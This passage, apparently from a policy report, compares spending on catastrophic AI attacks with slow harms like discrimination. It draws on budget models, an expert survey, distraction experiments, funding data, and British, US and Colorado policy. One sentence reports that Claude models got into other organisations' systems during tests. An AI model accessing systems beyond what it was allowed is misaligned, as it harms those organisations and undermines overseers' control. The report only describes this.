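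This comparison also needs a consistent baseline. The 1.2 points are what AI adds to an existing risk, while the 60,000 are all the people the filter wrongly rejects. If human recruiters would have wrongly rejected 45,000 people, the filter adds only 15,000 wrongful rejections, and the exchange rate in the first row falls from 50 to 12.5. An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues asked whether the panel was supposed to judge AI's absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI.

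### Why the smaller harm should still get money

The best way to divide a budget between two harms depends on how much harm the next pound spent on each would prevent. The first measures against a neglected problem are often the cheapest and most effective, so the smaller harm may deserve some of the money even when the other is clearly larger.

In this invented example, attacks cause 100 units of expected harm, slow harms cause 40, and the government has 3 units of money to spend. Spending x on attacks reduces their expected harm to 100e^(−x), and spending y on slow harms reduces theirs to 40e^(−y). Each unit of money spent on either problem removes about 63% of that problem's remaining harm, so it prevents less than the unit before.

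1. A little more money for attacks prevents harm at a rate of 100e^(−x), and a little more for slow harms prevents it at a rate of 40e^(−y).
2. If one rate is higher, moving money there reduces the total. At the best split the rates must therefore be equal, so 100e^(−x) = 40e^(−y).
3. Taking logarithms gives x − y = ln(100/40), or about 0.92.
4. Since x + y = 3, x is about 1.96 and y about 1.04.

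This split leaves about 14 units of each harm, or 28 in total. Spending everything on reducing attack harm would leave 5 units of it and all 40 units of slow harm, or 45 in total. Even a crude equal split would leave only 31.

Spending the whole budget on preventing attacks is best only if the last bit of money still prevents at least as much harm as the first bit spent on slow harms would. With a budget of 3 units, attacks would have to cause at least e³ (about 20) times as much harm as the slow harms. If 50 rejections are as bad as one death, the filter does as much harm as 1,200 deaths a year. The epidemic with α at 1.1 is 11 times as bad, which is below that threshold despite the heavy tail. The best split would then spend about 0.3 of the 3 units on reducing the filter's harm.

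The case for splitting the budget is weaker when money is short. With a budget of 1, the threshold falls from 20 to about 2.7, and the best split in the original example puts 0.96 of it into preventing attacks. A small office therefore has a much better reason to specialise than a whole government does.

Splitting also protects against mistakes about which harm is larger. If slow harms turned out to cause 100 units and attacks 40, the 1.96 and 1.04 split would leave 41 units of harm, while spending everything on preventing attacks would leave 102.

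The derivation assumes that money works equally well against both harms. If it worked only a tenth as well against attacks, the best split would give slow harms slightly more than half the budget, about 1.53 units, even though they are the smaller problem. Fixed costs can also affect the split. If a pathogen laboratory cost 2.5 units to open and half a laboratory were useless, the government might have to choose between funding it fully and not funding it at all. These are good reasons to change the shares, but the fact that attacks are worse does not by itself justify giving slow harms nothing.

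### Planning for the worst case

One alternative to expected harm is the maximin rule, which chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust forecasts. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues in *Maximin* (2020) that it is usually a terrible rule for regulators. He makes an exception for some very grave dangers, particularly when officials cannot assign probabilities or when the distribution has a heavy tail. Even then, he urges caution if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large benefits.

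The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is and how bad all the other outcomes are. Suppose one policy reduces the worst imaginable epidemic from 1,000,000 deaths to 999,000, and another prevents all 60,000 wrongful rejections every year. A policymaker following maximin would choose the first, even if the epidemic had a one in a billion chance of happening. People must also agree on which outcome is worst. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a pandemic would follow the same rule but prepare for the dictatorship.

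The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly drastic conclusion while still using probabilities. His "dismal theorem", from a 2009 paper on the economics of catastrophic climate change, assumes that a loss hurts more the less people have left. If the probability of ruinous outcomes falls too slowly to offset their growing severity, the expected loss is infinite, and in theory society should give up almost anything for a little more protection. Weitzman thought a few other dangers might have the same structure, including pandemics and runaway computer systems.

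The epidemic model has a simpler version of this problem. When α is 1 or less, the average number of deaths is infinite, because the chance of larger epidemics falls too slowly as their size increases. This may be true of real epidemics. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), fitted models to historical epidemics and found tails about this heavy.

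William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how people value extreme losses. If the possible loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite. With α at exactly 1 and deaths capped at 8 billion, for example, the epidemic adds roughly 14,000 expected deaths a year. The theorem is a good warning against leaving extreme outcomes out of a calculation, but it is a poor way to set a budget. If it applies to several dangers at once, a government can't rank one infinite loss above another.

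### Working backwards from the cost

American security agencies have often been unable to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. For some rules, they instead calculated how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost, a method called break-even analysis. The Transportation Security Administration did this for its 2016 rule on airport body scanners.

Suppose a DNA screening programme costs $300 million a year, and again value each life at $10 million. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, so the programme would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of one by 0.03 percentage points, a fortieth of the 1.2 points in the example. To break even on the same budget, a programme of hiring audits would have to prevent 15,000 of the 60,000 wrongful rejections, valued at $20,000 each. Officials who can't agree on the chance of an epidemic might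 still agree on whether screening would remove a fortieth of the added risk.

Officials can make almost any security measure pass a break-even test by imagining a bigger attack. If they assume the epidemic would kill 1.1 million people instead, screening needs to reduce the yearly chance by only about 1 in 37,000. Auditors could check the 15,000 rejections, but nobody could later check whether screening had reduced the chance of an epidemic by that much. Break-even analysis also doesn't rank two programmes that both pass. It is still the most useful of these alternatives for a legislature, because legislators can debate the narrower question of whether a particular measure would work instead of arguing about an unknowable probability.

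### Rights and very small losses

Some people reject weighing these harms against each other. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of breaking them. This theory underlies the claim that a welfare agency can't make up for discrimination by buying vaccines.

The theory helps much less when a government is deciding how to protect people from others, such as private employers and terrorists, because the government can't prevent every violation and has to choose which to work on. Absolute constraints also become harder to defend as the stakes rise. Nozick left open whether people might break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, somebody has to decide how bad the horror must be, which requires the comparison that the constraints were supposed to avoid.

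A different view allows weighing but limits which losses can be added together. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) imagines a worker trapped under fallen equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because none of them would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, a billion people's slight loss of trust in the news could never outweigh one death. The view is less clear about discrimination, which can ruin a person's career, a much more serious loss than missing part of a football match.

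The usual objection is that people routinely accept small risks of death for small conveniences, such as driving to the shops, and governments let them. The epidemic can also look like a collection of tiny losses, because 1,200 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people give each person about a 1 in 7 million chance of dying. If governments may never add up tiny losses, they would have to ignore that risk too. Defenders can reply that people who die in an epidemic lose everything, and that the severity of each victim's loss matters, not how small the risk was beforehand. But the same reply applies to slow harms, since a few of the people who trust medical advice slightly less will refuse a treatment and die as a result.

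### What 272 experts said about both kinds of harm

In the MIT and University of Queensland survey, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate attacks and slow harms on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

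For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among the survey's five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with them. Of the five most severe risks, false information is the closest to declining trust, and its average fell from 12.8% to 7% with the measures, according to PPC Land. Saeri and colleagues show the averages for discrimination and loss of privacy only in charts, but with the measures both are between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed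 at 5% or more and only five others stayed above 10%.

If all catastrophes were equally bad, weapons and cyberattacks would therefore pose about 1.2 to 2.4 times as much catastrophic risk as discrimination or loss of privacy, after mitigation. This is far below the twentyfold gap that would justify spending the whole budget on preventing attacks in the budget example. The survey also weakly supports the example's assumption that measures work about equally well against both kinds of harm. The experts estimated that mitigation would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 45% for false information, but they may have imagined different measures with different costs.

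The most doubtful assumption is that all catastrophes are equally bad. The survey's top level includes both a million deaths and a total surveillance state, and Saeri and colleagues doubt that such harms are equivalent. If a typical weapons catastrophe were ten times as bad as a typical discrimination catastrophe, the ratio would be 12 to 24 instead of 1.2 to 2.4, and spending everything on preventing attacks might be right after all.

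Under the definitions published by MIT FutureTech, which led the survey, the experts also had to use the highest severity level that applied to any kind of harm. A privacy disaster costing more than $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic even without a surveillance state. One expert thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of AI bias below $20 billion a year, even with mitigation. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, the financial threshold for a catastrophe, without any single disaster. Another expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophic harm. The two may have disagreed mainly about whether to add up the costs of discrimination over several years.

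News reports have left out some of these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale "that could kill millions". But a blackout across several countries would also count as catastrophic, even if it killed far fewer people, so the 20% is not an estimate of the chance that millions will die.

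The survey's average severity scores are even less suitable for dividing a budget. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates each score as a weighted average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 to 5. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm therefore scores 3, as does a risk with an equal chance of negligible and catastrophic harm. If harm is measured in deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second has an expected toll of more than 500,000. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, and the expert who gave discrimination no chance of catastrophe would have scored it 3.3. The small gap between those scores is a poor guide to the difference in expected deaths.

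Self-selection may have raised all the estimates, because people who worry about AI are probably more likely to take part. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so different groups judged different harms. There were 84 people with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 100 in discrimination and 106 in privacy. If security specialists are generally more pessimistic than lawyers, that difference explains part of the gap between the estimates for these risks.

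One question avoided this last problem, because every expert could choose from the 24 risks up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, but 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, the same share as chose dangerous AI capabilities. The experts were almost as worried about this slow harm as about attacks, although their answers don't show how large they expected either harm to be.

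Adding up the percentages also doesn't give the total risk from AI. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and may affect each other. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

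The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established approaches to managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the estimates are roughly right, that is a good reason to spend more on AI risks overall, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide the money. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and a government would need to know both to work out its own version of the budget example.

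## Whether attention to catastrophe draws attention away from slow harms

Critics often call warnings of catastrophe a distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses big AI companies of flooding public debate with possible future risks when they face regulation. Such warnings could distract by making the public worry less about discrimination or lost privacy, by taking news coverage away from those harms, or by using up legislators' time and funders' money. An experiment can test for an effect on worry, but an effect on the news would show up only in records of coverage over time, and an effect on policy only in budgets and votes.

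Arvind Narayanan used to accept the argument that attention to catastrophe distracts from slow harms, and now says he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he distinguishes people's opinions from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and says the evidence hasn't supported the argument for either.

### Three experiments on public worry

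The best evidence on worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would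 be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
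| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, and mostly left their ratings of present harms unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the result was consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The two experiments differed somewhat, since the May one included Britons and had each person rate only one statement about present harms. But even a fall of 0.42 would be less than a twentieth of the scale.

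These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read five headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader may see hundreds over several years. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose, so someone could give both kinds of harm 8 out of 10 and then write to their senator about only one. The existential headlines were about AI itself threatening humanity, so the results are less informative about warnings of terrorists using chatbots. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

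No replication of the experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals but as inconclusive about effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Researchers could also test whether stories about bias make people care less about catastrophe.

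### What the public worries about most

In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equally large impacts. Hoes and Gilardi report that participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, even after reading about existential threats.

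This ranking is compatible with the 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. A person can believe that and still think AI is much more likely to take their job. The participants who made the ranking came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender rather than a representative sample of voters, so it is only a rough guide to what voters want. Still, it gives politicians who follow public opinion no reason to drop slow harms.

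### The finite pool of worry

The distraction argument resembles an older idea, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis developed by the Princeton psychologist Elke Weber. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them worry less about others. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support the hypothesis, because some people came to doubt that climate change was real or serious.

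Covid-19 was a much harder test because it gave almost everyone a new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious climate change seemed to people showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. But people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began.

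Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as Covid drew more attention in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry is not.

The political scientist Oleg Smirnov, whose work TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above* describes, came to a different conclusion. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger as Covid cases and deaths rose, which Smirnov took as support for the hypothesis. Tweets are better evidence than surveys about attention, but surveys are better evidence about worry because they ask people directly, and people don't tweet about everything that worries them.

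People who hear warnings about AI catastrophe may therefore stay just as worried about bias but spend less time talking about it. Covid is an imperfect comparison, though, because it closed schools and killed millions, and so competed for attention far more strongly than any forecast about AI could. Warnings about catastrophe and reports of bias also concern the same technology, so a reader who starts with one may go on to the other.

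### What the news covers

Catastrophe did not dominate news about AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described some negative effect of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, discrimination in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6%, and economic harms such as job losses in about 25%.

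These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the harms, and in a test it put about 15% of them into a clearly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The existential figure also leaves out some stories about catastrophic misuse, because advice on building biological weapons was counted under "content safety", along with child abuse images and toxic speech.

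Broad categories can mislead in other ways. In a second analysis, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the categories of the MIT risk catalogue for six countries. In American articles, malicious use came up more often than discrimination and toxic content (31.1% against 20.2%). But malicious use included more than attacks, so the higher figure does not show that attacks got more coverage. Right-leaning outlets complained of governments making AI "woke" and left-leaning ones of far-right propaganda, and very few of the left-leaning outlets' stories were about terrorists and biological weapons. Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more than left-leaning ones did (36.1% against 24.9%), partly because they counted bias against conservatives.

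Neither analysis can show displacement, because each gives a single figure for a period of almost three years. Even yearly shares would be hard to interpret. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories on AI's harms one year, 10 of them about bias, and 60 the next year, 15 of them about bias. The share about bias has halved, but the number of stories about it has risen by 50%. The extra coverage of AI may have replaced stories on unrelated subjects.

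Search data comes closer to testing whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from slow harms. The warnings peaked in the spring of 2023, and Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards than before. An informal analysis later that year tried to isolate the effect of the warnings and found mostly small effects, in both directions. It assumed that nothing unmeasured had influenced both sets of searches, which is unlikely so soon after ChatGPT's release. The analysis is also three years old. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with the claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the warnings.

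### What large companies acknowledge

Discrimination is also the AI risk that the biggest companies mention most. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reviews annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 26% loss of privacy. None acknowledged the loss of a shared sense of reality, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned models acting against human goals.

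The risks companies acknowledged had no clear relation to those experts considered most severe. Companies may write about whatever could get them sued or hacked, which would explain why discrimination and cyberattacks come first. The study measured acknowledgement, which takes little effort, and could not link the companies' safeguards to particular risks. It also left out developers that are not publicly listed. The study is decent evidence that talk of catastrophe hasn't stopped companies from mentioning discrimination in their reports, but weak evidence about what they do.

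### What researchers study

Research on AI safety has grown much faster than research on AI ethics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers, which cover discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at about 5% to 7% of the total. By 2025, 6.4% of papers at the mainstream machine learning and language conferences were about safety and 4.2% were about ethics.

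Silva argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. This is good evidence that safety researchers seldom study racial discrimination, but it doesn't show that they have displaced the people who do, because the number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year.

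Most of the safety papers weren't about catastrophe either. Nearly three quarters dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them in tests, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 were mainly about controlling models, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, with just one on biological risk. Conference papers are therefore a poor place to look for evidence that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from slow harms.

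AI safety and AI ethics could still compete for people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, which suggests that few teams would have to choose between them. But they also found that about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, and those researchers could move to whichever field has jobs.

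### Where charitable money goes

The gap in funding is much wider than the gap in papers. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder concerned with catastrophic risks, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that two other funders, Longview and Macroscopic, are also giving large sums. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, and Macroscopic plans to give $100 million in 2026.

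The largest comparable effort on AI's present effects is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says the coalition will spread the $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Not all of the money will go to bias or privacy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security.

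Crowding out would require money to have moved from one cause to the other, which a tenfold gap in funding does not show. The Ford Foundation did not stop funding work on inequality to pay for pandemic research. Money for present harms seems to have grown too, since the comparable pledge Kamala Harris announced in 2023 was for $200 million. This supports the Future of Life Institute's old claim that the two causes draw on separate, growing pools of money. The gap could still do harm indirectly if better-paid safety jobs attract researchers who would otherwise have audited hiring software, or if legislators mostly hear from the side that can afford more lobbyists.

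### What gets a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what makes American state legislators take an interest in AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

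Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34%, and expert information raised it by 28%. Legislative offices responded equally to the ethical and competitive versions. According to The Living Library, one story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A story about one victim of a slow harm can therefore interest legislators as much as a story about international rivalry.

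That is encouraging for people who work on slow harms, but clicking on a link takes far less commitment than voting for a bill, and none of the emails compared a slow harm with a catastrophe. Public worry may also help less than advocates hope. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public discussion of AI's economic effects influenced policymakers' attention, but public discussion of its ethical effects did not. If so, legislators could turn to other issues while voters stayed worried about bias.

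Government decisions about what public bodies work on are more direct evidence. In 2025, Britain removed bias from the issues its AI institute works on, so in at least one public body, security displaced work on a slow harm. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether warnings of catastrophe caused it.

A variation on the email experiment could directly test whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to slow harms. Researchers could send half of the offices a message about AI and bioweapons and the other half a message unrelated to AI, then invite all of them to a webinar on biased hiring software. If 3% of offices normally signed up, a trial with 3,650 offices in each group would have about a 78% chance of detecting a fall to 2%. A rise in sign-ups would suggest that warnings of catastrophe make legislators more interested in AI's other harms.

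## What governments have chosen to prioritise

Since the start of 2025, authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union have continued or expanded their work on AI-enabled attacks. Each has also dropped, weakened or postponed a measure meant to prevent discrimination. These choices are weak evidence that the authorities put catastrophe first, because they have also acted against other gradual harms, such as fake nude images, and the officials who weakened anti-discrimination rules mostly gave reasons unrelated to bioweapons or infrastructure attacks.

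### Britain takes bias off its institute's list

When Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, he wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, narrowed its remit when the institute was renamed in February 2025. The new remit covers the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech, according to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

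In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they are right, the institute never did much of the work on bias that Sunak promised, so the new remit took little away. It would still be unclear who would deal with scandals like those over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, a question raised by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

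Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a partial answer in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems do what their makers promise. But the challenge was a single competition that had already picked its four winners in 2024.

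In 2023 the government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute and up to £400,000 into the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a ratio of at least 250 to 1. It later announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which covers faults of every kind, including bias. The ratio is a fair comparison of the institute with the one bias programme that Kyle named, but it exaggerates the gap in what Britain spends on the two kinds of harm, because testing frontier models requires expensive computing and the equality and data protection regulators also work on bias.

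Kyle came closer than his American or European counterparts to arguing that severe risks deserve priority. He cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. There may have been other motives. On the day of the renaming he announced a partnership with Anthropic to promote economic growth, and in the same week Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI at a Paris summit. The new remit excluded bias, but the institute has kept working on some other slow harms. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots.

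### Washington rebuilds half of an order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered both catastrophic misuse and slower harms. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and started work on screening orders of synthetic DNA. It also told agencies to issue guidance to keep landlords, benefit offices and federal contractors from discriminating through software. The White House (2024) reported the following July that a hiring drive had brought in more than 200 AI specialists for national security and other work.

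President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the revocation ended both halves of the order at once, the administration's later actions are better evidence of which half it prioritises. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI has kept working with the companies, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

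Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also proposed deleting references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the NIST risk framework. The plan therefore brought back Biden's concern with biological attacks but would remove two slow harms from the standard guidance for American companies.

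The US government has kept some protection against slow harms from its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI and assess its likely effects before using it for decisions that affect people's rights, such as who receives a benefit. It also told them to give people a way to appeal. Someone who loses benefits because of a federal agency's software should therefore still have some recourse, but the guidance does not protect job applicants rejected by a private employer's software.

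### An accord about weapons and hacking

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
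2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
4. a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord's first layer lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and adds that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways. It does not list discrimination or privacy. The accord does mention trust, but as customers' and the public's confidence in the companies' products.

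Recent accidents may explain the choice of dangers just as well as any general theory of catastrophe. Infosecurity Magazine links the passage on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

The accord is good evidence of which dangers the White House thinks of first, but weaker evidence of what the administration would give up to prevent them, because it commits no public money and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that the six companies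 had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### The states change places

The best-known state AI laws of 2024 mostly addressed slow harms. That May, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination. Four months later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

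By the summer of 2026 the positions had reversed. California had passed SB 53, and New York had passed the similar RAISE Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Colorado, meanwhile, had repealed the main duty in its law before it took effect.

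Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It defined discrimination to include unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the law exempted systems that an organisation used to widen its applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

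KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Polis had reservations about the law when he signed it, long before anyone sued, and that five other leading Colorado Democrats later voiced similar concerns and successfully pressed for a delay. On 17 March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened proposed a much narrower law.

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general to suspend enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189,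 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The first votes on it were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The lawsuit probably added urgency, but it is a poor explanation for the whole retreat because the working group had proposed a narrower law three weeks before. Federal pressure also predated the lawsuit. Jacobs reports in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law* that Trump singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order and warned that it might force models to "produce false results".

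### What Colorado kept

The replacement keeps most of what the old law gave to individuals and removes most of what it required companies to do about groups.

| | Law of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | A duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Looking for bias | Risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments | Not required |
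| Informing the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Informing the person | Notice, then the main reasons, data sources and AI's share in the decision | Notice, then a plain description of the software's role within 30 days |
| Challenging a decision | Correction of wrong data and an appeal to a human | Correction of wrong data and human review where commercially reasonable |

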